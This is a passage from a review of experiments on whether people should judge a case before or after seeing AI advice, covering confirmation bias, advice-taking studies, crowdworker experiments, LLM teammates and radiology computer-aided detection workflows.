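Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the directions of the two clouds. The researchers fitted the weights separately for trials where the second cloud agreed with the person's choice and trials where it didn't. They measured confirmation bias as the difference between the two values of $w_2$, as the same group explains in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*.

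People gave the second cloud more weight when it agreed with their choice. They showed no such difference with the first cloud, which they had seen before choosing. Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern in 21 people who saw eight numbers, said whether their average was above or below 50, saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen. In the cloud experiment, the bias followed the person's choice more closely than what the first cloud showed. This suggests that people who misjudge the first cloud then favour evidence that supports their mistake.

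Hints from outside have a similar but weaker effect. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, showed 30 people twelve discs, one at a time, and asked them to estimate where the discs were coming from. Halfway through, participants either judged whether the source was to the left or right, or received a cue that they knew was correct 75% of the time. In both cases they gave more weight to the next discs if those agreed with the choice or cue. The bias was stronger after their own choice, even though their choices were less accurate than the cues on the analysed trials (58.9% against 67.1%).

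This is the closest that laboratory work on perception comes to comparing a user's first answer with an early AI answer, and it suggests that the user's own answer distorts how they judge later evidence more than the AI's does. The result is hard to apply directly to radiologists because the bias affected only the first two of the six later discs, and each disc appeared for a tenth of a second.

More encouragingly, the visual areas of the brain that the researchers examined registered discs that contradicted the choice about as precisely as discs that agreed with it, though the contradicting discs contributed less to the final estimate. Since the information was still there, Park and colleagues think incentives or training could get people to use it.

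A first answer can also affect which evidence people look at. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports an experiment in which people gathered more information about the option they had already picked, especially when they were confident, and then tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what participants saw. That seems at odds with the dots experiment, where participants had no control over the evidence and still showed a bias. Perhaps people weigh evidence unevenly even when they don't choose it, and choosing it adds a larger distortion. If so, a tool that shows users its main evidence against their answer should work better than one that lets them browse for it.

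### When holding back an answer helps

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel provide the best-known evidence that people make more accurate estimates when they have no opinion of their own. In their first study, 34 people estimated the calories in foods such as an orange, saw estimates from five others, and gave a final estimate. Their average error fell from 91.2 calories to 76.2. Another 33 people saw six estimates for foods identified only by a letter, and their average error was lower still, at 66.0.

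The people who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases. They had six opinions, including their own, but were only about as accurate as the average of two opinions picked at random, which was off by 74.1. The average of all six was off by only 55.2, so the blindfolded group also wasted information, though less than the group that knew the food.

In the second study, people who knew the food saw six estimates straight away, without giving one of their own first. Their error was 76.0, almost the same as in the first study, which suggests that knowing the food was enough to make people favour some estimates over others, even without a first answer. The comparison is rough because the second study had different participants, who saw one more outside opinion. Of the conditions in the three studies, this one is closest to an AI-first workflow, since people saw the case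 and the advice together, and it gave no advantage over answering first.

In the third study, people gave a blindfolded estimate, learned the name of the food, and could then revise. They changed their estimate about 80% of the time. Learning the name made them feel that their own knowledge was helping and raised their confidence from 44% to 60%, but their estimates did not become more accurate (the error went from 63.9 to 66.2). They still did better than people who knew the name from the start (an error of 78.2).

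In Rader and colleagues' age experiments, by contrast, answering first worked better. Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. Most people are fairly good at judging ages and poor at counting calories, so a first guess is more useful when judging ages. Rader and colleagues gave a single piece of advice, which was sometimes absurd, while the calorie estimates came in groups of five or six, which made an absurd one easy to spot. And the blindfolded people in the third study had to turn the advice into an estimate of their own before they learned the name, whereas people in the age experiments could look at the face right after seeing the advice.

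Holding back from forming a judgment makes most sense when the user knows little that the advice doesn't already contain, or when several independent sources are available. Answering first makes most sense when the advice is a single answer that could be badly wrong and the user can see enough of the case to notice the error. Medical AI tools are usually closer to the second situation, but a newcomer using a tool much better than they are is closer to the first. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel themselves say that suspending judgment matters less for someone who knows more than their advisors, and that blindfolding people may not be practical outside the laboratory.

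Their experiments used only numbers, but they cite a 2003 study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt as a sign that the problem extends to choices. In that study, people who had first picked one of three options made less use of what other group members told them.

In all three calorie studies, the plain average beat every group of people, which suggests another use for a decide-first workflow. Both the user's first answer and the AI's are on record, so a formula could combine them without anyone having to overcome their own bias. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a medical panel that worked roughly like this, where the administrator averaged the doctors' opinions and wasn't allowed to express one. But a formula would leave out details that only the user noticed, such as a dog's fever, and noticing them is the main reason to have a user at all.

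### What it takes to beat the AI alone

Suppose that the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, each case has two possible answers, and the two make independent errors. There are four kinds of case:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 56% | 14% |
| **User wrong** | 24% | 6% |

With two options, the user and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Assume that the user keeps the answer in those cases. They disagree in the other 38%. Let $s$ be the user's switch rate when the AI is right and $r$ the switch rate when the AI is wrong. The share of correct final answers is then

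$$0.56+0.24\,s+0.14\,(1-r)$$

A user who almost never revises, as the radiologists at Mars rarely did, gains almost nothing from the AI. Switching 5% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, raises accuracy from 70% to 70.5%. Always switching gives 80%, the AI's own accuracy. A user who switches 60% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong reaches 80.2%, only 0.2 points better than always switching, despite being twice as likely to follow good advice as bad.

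To beat the AI, the user has to rescue more cases than they spoil. They rescue a case by keeping a right answer when the AI is wrong, and spoil one by keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right:

$$0.14\,(1-r)>0.24\,(1-s)$$

For a user with accuracy $h$ and an AI with accuracy $a$, still assuming independent errors, this becomes

$$\frac{1-r}{1-s}>\frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)}$$

The left side is how many times as often the user holds firm when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In the example, this ratio has to exceed 1.71 for the user to beat the AI, and a user who switches 60% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong reaches 1.75. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than eight. A user who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong can never beat a more accurate AI. If the user always follows the AI when it is right, keeping even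 one right answer when it is wrong makes them more accurate than the AI.

A user can do this by knowing which of their own answers are likely to be right. Suppose the same user is 90% accurate on half the cases and 50% accurate on the rest, and can tell which is which, while the AI is 80% accurate on both. The user should keep their own answers on the first half and take the AI's on the second, which makes the final answers 85% accurate, with $s$ at 83% and $r$ at 36%. The confidence ratings in the previous section are meant to help users tell these cases apart, and so keep $s$ well above $r$.

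The gain also depends on independent errors, because the user's own answer can't correct the AI where both are wrong. An AI that sees the user's answer and copies it makes shared errors more likely, and people influence human advisors in the same way. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who reveal their own view when asking for advice gain less from averaging it with the advice, because they introduce shared errors. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that thinking a question through first makes people more likely to reveal their view.

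Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of the condition. It doesn't assume that the user's and the AI's errors are independent, only that the user keeps the answer when both agree. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the user is more often right than wrong when overruling the AI. They check this against seven clinical studies, in all of which users decided before seeing the AI's answer. The switch rates below come from their counts.

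| Task | Doctors' first answers | AI | Final answers | Switched when AI right | Switched when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
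| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

In every study, doctors switched more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and their final answers were better than their first ones. But their final answers beat the AI's in only three studies, and in all three their first answers were already slightly better than the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts fit overconfidence better, as the advice experiments would predict. On the knee MRIs, doctors kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 disputes where they were right and the AI was wrong, so they were still correcting the AI. But they also kept it in 238 of the 284 disputes where the AI was right. Even if they had never accepted a wrong answer, they would have been less accurate than the AI. The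 same is true of the heart tracings and the bleeding study. Without an AI-first group for comparison, we can't tell how much of the doctors' overconfidence came from answering first.

Doctors accepted correct advice around 80% of the time in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies, compared with 16% to 41% in the rest. Only those two studies used a real AI tool, while the others simulated one. A simulated AI may give doctors fewer reasons to change their minds than a real one, but the tasks and the doctors also differed, and the X-ray study was small, with 288 judgments in all.

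## Experiments with the general public

Those seven clinical studies lacked an AI-first group. To include one, researchers have to assign people at random to one workflow or the other. They have mostly done this with members of the public, hired online for a few dollars to do tasks that need little training. These participants have less at stake than a radiologist and less expertise to defend, but there are hundreds of them, and the researchers know the right answers to the tasks.

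### Risky defendants and bad loans

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people to read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each one was to be rearrested or miss court before trial. In a second task, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases, giving estimates in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen trained a machine learning model for each task. One group never saw the model's predictions. An AI-first group saw the prediction next to the profile. A decide-first group gave an estimate from the profile alone, then saw the prediction and estimated again.

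Green and Chen scored each estimate, and paid people, by the formula

$$\text{score}=1-(\text{prediction}-\text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the bad thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who puts a defendant's risk at 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 otherwise.

The decide-first group did best in both tasks. Its average score was 0.782 on defendants, against 0.774 for the AI-first group, and 0.813 on loans, against 0.802. Both differences are statistically significant but very small. Green and Chen calculate that the AI-first group would have caught up if the model had been about 1% better.

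About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were rearrested, so someone who ignored the profiles and entered 30% every time would have scored about 0.781, as good as the decide-first group and better than the AI-first group. The same approach on loans would have scored 0.806, which falls between the two groups. Participants may not have known how common the bad outcomes were, so the comparison between groups is still valid. But the decide-first group was not necessarily better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

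The decide-first group's advantage seems to have come largely from practice. Their first estimates, made before they saw the model's prediction for that case, averaged 0.772 on defendants and 0.799 on loans, compared with 0.750 and 0.757 for people who never saw the model. These first estimates were almost as good as those of the AI-first group, who could see the model's prediction. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's predictions on earlier cases taught people to make better predictions of their own. They could have learned something as simple as the usual range of risks. Another group learned the true outcome after every case, which made their predictions worse because they started predicting 0% and 100% more often.

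Deciding first did not make people more discerning. In both tasks, participants who decided first and happened to get a more accurate batch of predictions rated the model as less accurate. They also relied on it no more when its predictions were good than when they were bad.

A later experiment found no difference between the two orders. Fogliato, who went on to lead the study of the radiologists at Mars, ran it with other colleagues in 2021. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data and describes the set-up. The 531 participants predicted whether offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested. For the first 14 offenders, they saw no algorithmic prediction and learned the true outcome each time. For the other 26, they saw an algorithm's risk prediction, either with the offender's profile or after making their own prediction.

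Those 14 practice cases might explain why the result differs from Green and Chen's. If deciding first helped in 2019 mainly because people learned the task by doing it, it would help less once everybody had practised. Yes-or-no predictions are also a coarse measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses the experiment, notes that no fixed rule connects the probabilities participants gave with their yes-or-no answers, so some changes in opinion could have left the answer unchanged.

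### Taking the carbohydrates off the plate

People in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had a better chance of spotting the AI's mistakes than people do in risk prediction, where nobody can tell from a profile that the model is wrong. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was simulated and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it left out the main source of carbohydrates. For example, if the plate held steak, beans and a heap of rice, it might list only the steak and beans and suggest replacing the beans.

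The analysis covers 199 people, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant worked through two blocks of twelve scored meals, with a different interface in each block. The AI was wrong on three meals per block. Some blocks had no AI. In others, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation of how many carbohydrates it would save and how similar it would taste, and sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. The remaining blocks used one of the three forcing designs, in which participants made their own decision before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

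| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time under forcing. They made other mistakes equally often in both conditions.

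Yet accuracy over all the meals was the same, so the forcing groups must have done worse where the AI was right. The table shows that they scored 27% on the meals where the AI was wrong and 57% overall. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, they must have scored about 67% on the rest, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lowered it by about five on the other three quarters, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

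If the gains and losses stayed the same, forcing would help whenever the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong on one meal in ten, forcing would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points. These estimates are rough, since the five-point loss comes from rounded averages and people would probably treat a better AI differently. Still, they suggest that experiments using an AI with a 25% error rate make forcing look better than it would with a newer, more accurate system. In this experiment, both groups scored well below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

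People who cite the study often leave out that the forcing designs improved decisions only where the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests such steps in AI-assisted writing, summarizes the earlier work as showing that stricter forcing functions improved decision quality and made the system less pleasant to use. The study's participants did like the forcing designs less.

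The study also doesn't show whether deciding first produced the benefit. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but each had only about 44 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. Taken at face value, the result weakens the case for asking people to decide first, because people who waited 30 seconds without recording an answer seem to have done about as well. The benefit may come from looking at the plate for a while without the AI, and a delay would provide that without the drawbacks of committing to an answer.

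Other forcing steps also don't ask people for a first answer. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one that left them something to work out, or none. People followed wrong suggestions less often with a partial explanation than with none, and least often with a full one. That doesn't fit the idea that people ignore complete explanations unless something makes them think. The tasks may explain the result, because people can check an explanation of a route or a spelling on the spot, whereas a figure for the carbohydrates in beans doesn't help them notice the missing rice.

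### Against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens, a task in which they could fully check the AI's advice. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules, such as "migraine and thirst and bloating and low blood pressure: tranquilizers". Usually two medicines fitted, and the better one treated more of the symptoms. The best medicine earned one point and the second-best half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average of 0.70 points. It gave a one-line reason for its recommendation.

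In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Half of them saw a 60-second countdown for each alien. The countdown turned red when it ran out, but they could still take longer.

Without the countdown, the AI-first and decide-first groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy (0.77 and 0.79), time taken, or how often they followed the AI's inferior recommendations (41% and 36%). With the countdown, the AI-first group followed inferior recommendations significantly more often than the decide-first group (59% and 44%), but accuracy still didn't differ significantly (0.74 and 0.76). The AI-first group presumably made up for its extra mistakes by accepting more of the good recommendations.

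People were also quicker when the AI went first, taking 41 seconds per alien against 55 when they decided first. At those speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the AI going first and about 22 when deciding first, so the AI-first group would treat far more aliens correctly. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, which gave the decide-first group a new 20-second countdown to reconsider each answer.

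Deciding first may help some people more than averages suggest. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split people into those who often followed the AI's inferior advice and those who rarely did. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the frequent followers scored 70% when they decided first and 55% when they saw the AI's advice first. The others gained nothing from deciding first and took longer. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing how people had behaved, so the result needs to be tested in a new study.

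The scores in the first two rows of the table below use Green and Chen's formula, and the figure for meals pools all three forcing designs.

| Task | No AI | AI first | Decide first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (Green and Chen) | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Loans (Green and Chen) | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
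| Aliens, no countdown (Swaroop and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Aliens, countdown (Swaroop and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

People who decided first did better in every row, but by one or two points at most, and only the first two differences are significant. Together with Fogliato's null result, this suggests that deciding first has either a real advantage that is too small to matter much or no advantage. The order affects which mistakes people make far more than how many they make.

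The last column varies more. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone only on the alien puzzles, where all the information was on the screen and anyone who had a minute could check a recommendation against the rules. Both orders work when people can verify an answer. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar logic puzzles make people think hard anyway, so a forcing function would add little.

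### Working with language models

Those AIs gave a recommendation and at most a short reason. Language models can argue at length, and people now use them for tasks without a fixed set of answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have started to cover this, but the ones described here don't vary whether people give their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's response.

Gor and colleagues had 23 experienced trivia players compete alongside 16 AI agents, which entrants to an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since surpassed. The question writers tried to make questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone. In one, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they guessed nitrogen. One AI teammate then described the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon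 with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept its original answer, which was correct.

Over 1,440 decisions, teams with AI did better than either the players or the AIs alone. By the researchers' count, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take a correct AI answer, and the AIs misled them 1.7% of the time. With practice, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. When players and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at picking the right side, so the teams had little to go on besides their own judgment. But every team guessed before it saw the AIs' answers, and teams that saw them straight away might have done worse, or just as well in less time.

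In *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people made investment decisions with two AI assistants. One gave recommendations, and the other asked people for the reasons behind their own decisions and built on those. The second led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with how people were already thinking, but the first offered more new ideas and took less effort to use. The second assistant's advantage could come from people setting out their reasons, from the assistant's comments on them, or from both. Separating these would take a third group that sets out its reasons and then gets an ordinary recommendation.

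### When measuring reliance changes it

Experiments that compare asking for people's judgment before and after showing them AI advice are fairly rare, largely because of how researchers measure reliance. To calculate switch rates, or how often people change their answer after seeing the advice, researchers ask everyone for an initial answer, so no group sees the advice first.

In a typical recent experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba tested how advice from several AIs affects people. The 348 participants each answered before seeing any predictions, because the researchers needed a first answer to compute reliance. They then saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Three AIs improved accuracy over one, and five added nothing further. People overrelied on the AIs when the AIs all agreed, and a single dissenting AI weakened this effect.

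These results are sound as comparisons between people who had decided first, but a product that displays three AI opinions as soon as a case opens might work differently. Unanimous AIs could be far more persuasive to someone who has no view yet, or less persuasive if people read the explanations only when the AIs disagree with their own answer. The same doubt applies to many findings on explanations and confidence displays.

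The first answer is also a poor record of what someone would have said without AI. In Green and Chen's experiment, the decide-first group's first estimates were better than those of people who never saw the model, so measuring the model's effect as the change from first to final answer misses most of it:

$$\underbrace{0.782-0.772}_{\text{first to final}}=\underbrace{(0.782-0.750)}_{\text{full effect}}-\underbrace{(0.772-0.750)}_{\text{already in the first answer}}$$

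The change from first to final answers is 0.010, smaller than the full effect of 0.032. On loans, the corresponding figures are 0.014 and 0.056. The change can also make the AI look more useful than it is, because people who know that help is coming may put less work into their first answers.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe a "skilling effect" that is close to the last term. It is the difference between people who have used an algorithm and then lose it and people who never had it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

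People can also revise an answer because they thought about it again. Gor and colleagues argue that recording the players' guess before they see the AIs' answers isolates the effect of the AI. But in 5.5% of cases, the teams ended up with a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. A clue in an AI's explanation may have helped a player remember the answer, or the players may have found it by talking for another minute, which they could have done without any AI.

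Leaving out the first answer also causes problems, because researchers then have to guess what it would have been. Many, including Buçinca and colleagues and Swaroop and colleagues, count how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong, but this includes people who would have made the same mistake without it. Green and Chen instead took the difference between each estimate made after seeing the model's prediction and the average estimate of a group without the model, then divided it by the difference between the model's prediction and that average. Suppose two people would have put a defendant's risk at 20% and 60%, an average of 40%, and the model says 50%. If both ignore the model, the formula gives the first an influence of −2 and the second +2. These average to zero, which is correct, but both individual figures are wrong because the model influenced neither person.

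For the decide-first group, the baseline was each person's own first estimate, so the two groups' figures aren't comparable. This affects one of the paper's most striking results. When the model's prediction was higher than people's own, it raised estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.38 in the AI-first group and 0.07 in the decide-first group, a fall of more than 80%. But the decide-first figure excludes any bias already in people's own estimates, while the AI-first figure includes it. A simpler measure in the same paper avoids this problem because it only compares final estimates with the model's predictions. By this measure, people leaned towards higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones by 2.3 percentage points in the AI-first group and 0.6 in the decide-first group. So deciding first probably reduced the bias, but the 80% figure isn't a reliable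 measure of how much.

### Designs that avoid the problem

The simplest solution is to compare the results of separate groups instead of measuring switches. Buçinca and colleagues' figures for correct answers allow this comparison. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI got 49% right. Seeing the suggestion at once lowered that figure by 41 points, and seeing it under a forcing design lowered it by 22. This method doesn't require anyone to give a first answer, and it accounts for people who would have made the mistake anyway, because the no-AI group includes such people too. It works only if the groups judge the same cases and the researchers report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

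None of these experiments includes a group that answers, looks at the case again without any AI, and answers a second time. Comparing such a group with the decide-first group would show how much of each revision comes from the AI and how much from a second look. Researchers testing something else, such as explanations, could run each version in both orders to see whether an explanation helps only people who have already decided. They seldom use both orders, probably because it doubles the number of groups.

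Researchers can also randomise the advice. Half of the participants see an AI predict that a certain defendant will be rearrested, and the other half see it predict that he won't. If 70% of the first half predict a rearrest and 45% of the second half do, the advice changed the share predicting a rearrest by 25 percentage points. Researchers can measure this effect in people who decide first and in people who see the advice immediately, then compare the effects. The facial recognition study with randomly assigned similarity scores used the same principle. This method suits simulated AIs, but researchers couldn't use it with real patients.

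Researchers who still want switch rates could ask only some participants for a first answer and check whether the others end up with the same final answers. Asking everyone on some cases and not on others would save money, but it is risky because the way people are advised on some cases can affect how they behave on others. Some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants got a random mix of no AI, AI-first and decide-first puzzles. Without time pressure, they followed inferior AI-first advice more often than people who got AI-first advice every time. Noti and Chen similarly found in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) that people relied more on advice that they received less often. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked under time pressure also kept up their speed after it was removed, so the researchers used separate groups in the second experiment.

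Wang and Baiocchi address such spillovers with a design they call a stepped double wedge. One group has the algorithm throughout and another never has it. A third group starts without it, with members getting it at different points, and a fourth starts with it, with members losing it at different points. On any given day, researchers can compare new users with long-time users to measure the effect of habit, and people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it to see whether their skills have changed. The design doesn't require people to give a first answer, since every comparison is between the results of different people. The same schedule could move people between AI-first and decide-first screens to test whether an advantage like the one Green and Chen found lasts beyond 40 cases. Because the design leaves few people on each schedule, a trial of a given size estimates the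 overall effect less precisely than one that simply splits people into users and non-users.

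## Experiments with doctors and radiologists

Doctors' first answers draw on years of training, so skipping them wastes more than skipping online participants' guesses about carbohydrates. Radiologists were also among the first professionals to face the question of whether to make their own judgment before seeing a computer's advice. They were already using software that marks suspicious spots on scans when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued its first guidance on testing such programs in 2012.

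### Second readers and concurrent readers

A computer-aided detection (CAD) program marks places on an image that may be abnormal, such as a possible nodule (a small lump) on a lung scan, and the radiologist decides whether each one is. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes two ways of using CAD. With a *concurrent reader*, the radiologist can see the program's results while interpreting the scan, which makes this an AI-first workflow. With a *second reader*, a decide-first workflow, the results appear only after the radiologist has read the scan. According to the guide, regulators had not yet licensed programs that read the scan first and leave the radiologist only to check the results.

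In the simplest form of second reading, the radiologist keeps all their findings and considers only whether to add what the program marked. The program can't make them drop a nodule, but it can lead them to add false alarms, and they have to go over the scan again. Concurrent reading avoids the extra pass, but the radiologist may only glance at unmarked areas, as with the unflagged fluid around the dog's lung.

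In the United States, the choice affects what a manufacturer has to test. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises manufacturers designing a study to consider when the marks appear ("concurrent or second read"), as well as their size, shape and number. US rules require makers of many such programs to show that doctors perform better with the program when they use it as instructed. A company that has tested its program only as a second reader therefore has no evidence to support selling it as a concurrent one.

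A program's official purpose can also specify when users see its output. The FDA authorised QuantX, which helps radiologists judge lesions on breast MRI scans, as a second reader in 2017, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide for specialists in medical regulation. By contrast, the intended use of a dental program from Overjet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, is "concurrent read" detection of dark areas around the roots of teeth, according to a database of FDA clearances (Innolitics, 2023).

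Both uses seem to help radiologists find more lung nodules. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined seven studies of CT scans and compared radiologists' sensitivity (the share of real nodules they found) with and without software. In the five studies of second reading, sensitivity ranged from 21% to 73% without the software and from 38% to 86% with it. In the three studies of concurrent reading (one study tried both), it rose from 64–72% to 80–84%. Overall, radiologists were 1.39 times as likely to find a nodule with the software (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79).

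These figures can't show which use is better, because each study compared reading with software to reading without it. In some of the second-reading studies, radiologists found only a fifth of the nodules without the software, which left far more room for improvement. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found more with the software. Singh and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the same radiologists read the same scans with and without help and the studies didn't report the data needed to correct for this.

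The reading times are even less conclusive. Second reading took 78 seconds longer per scan on average than reading without software, and concurrent reading took 11 seconds less. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval for concurrent reading runs from about eight minutes faster to about eight minutes slower. Second reading probably does take longer, because the radiologist finishes an ordinary reading before seeing the software's output.

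An earlier review, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (2021), covers concurrent reading of chest X-rays and CT scans. Sensitivity rose in 11 of the 12 studies that reported it, by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and stayed the same in the other. Specificity, the share of cases without the condition that doctors correctly cleared, rose in five of the eight studies that reported it and fell in three. So in some studies doctors using software just reported more abnormalities, while in others they were better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

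Few studies compare the two uses directly. The European guide describes the evidence for lung nodules as limited and mixed. Several studies found that concurrent reading was faster, with minimally poorer results, but they often tested only one task. A radiologist checking a chest scan for nodules also has to look for other abnormalities, and marks that speed up the search for nodules may not help find those, or may distract from them.

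### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

The CAD comparisons mostly don't separate cases where the software was right from those where it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues did separate them, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars. Each radiologist read 40 dog X-rays and judged 33 findings on each X-ray. Eleven saw the tool's figures with the image, and eight saw them only after making their own judgments. To set the correct answers, the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 other specialists who had already labelled the image had marked it. They deliberately included many images on which these specialists disagreed.

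Radiologists' final answers matched the tool's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the decide-first group. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but looks trivial. The tool flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who left all 33 at "absent" on every image would also have matched it 89% of the time.

The AI-first group marked 71% of flagged findings as present, and the decide-first group marked 65%. The difference came mainly from flagged findings that didn't need immediate care, where the figures were 76% and 65%. On critical ones they were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and paid less attention to the flags. They decided to split the findings this way after seeing the results, so this pattern needs confirming.

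The red triangle also let the researchers separate its influence from that of the evidence behind it, because an estimate of 61%, which came with a triangle, is hardly better evidence than one of 59%, which didn't. In the AI-first group, radiologists marked 20% of findings as present when the estimate was just below the cut-off and 48% when it was just above, a jump of 28 points. In the decide-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Those radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their jump must come from the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a better estimate than the full 28 points of how much the triangle influenced radiologists who saw it from the start.

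The decide-first group changed 70 of its 10,560 answers. In 47 of these, a radiologist added a finding that the tool had flagged, and in 18, a radiologist removed one that it hadn't. Overall, the group revised about 5% of the findings on which it had first disagreed with the tool. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies revised far more often, but they mostly answered one question per case. A radiologist with 33 answers on the screen can easily pass over a few disagreements, especially minor ones.

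| | Accuracy | False alarms among absent findings | Missed among present findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool alone | 94% | 6% | 18% |
| AI first | 91% | 8% | 16% |
| Decide first | 90% | 9% | 17% |

None of the differences between the two groups of radiologists is statistically significant. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would be right 93% of the time and outscore both groups.

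The order mattered more when Fogliato and colleagues analyzed the cases where the tool was right separately from those where it was wrong. They did this only for findings on which specialists usually agree, because on other findings it is hard to tell whether the tool is wrong or the X-ray is debatable. When the tool was right, the AI-first group was 96% accurate and the decide-first group 94%. When it was wrong, the AI-first group was 62% accurate and the decide-first group 66%. These gaps are about as large as their margins of error, but they match the pattern in the experiments with the public.

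Taken at face value, deciding first gained four points when the tool was wrong and lost two when it was right. It would therefore improve accuracy only if the tool was wrong on more than a third of the findings:

$$4p>2\,(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $p$ is the tool's error rate. Across all findings the tool was wrong 6% of the time, and at that rate deciding first would lose about 1.6 points. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the same calculation gave a break-even point of 21%.

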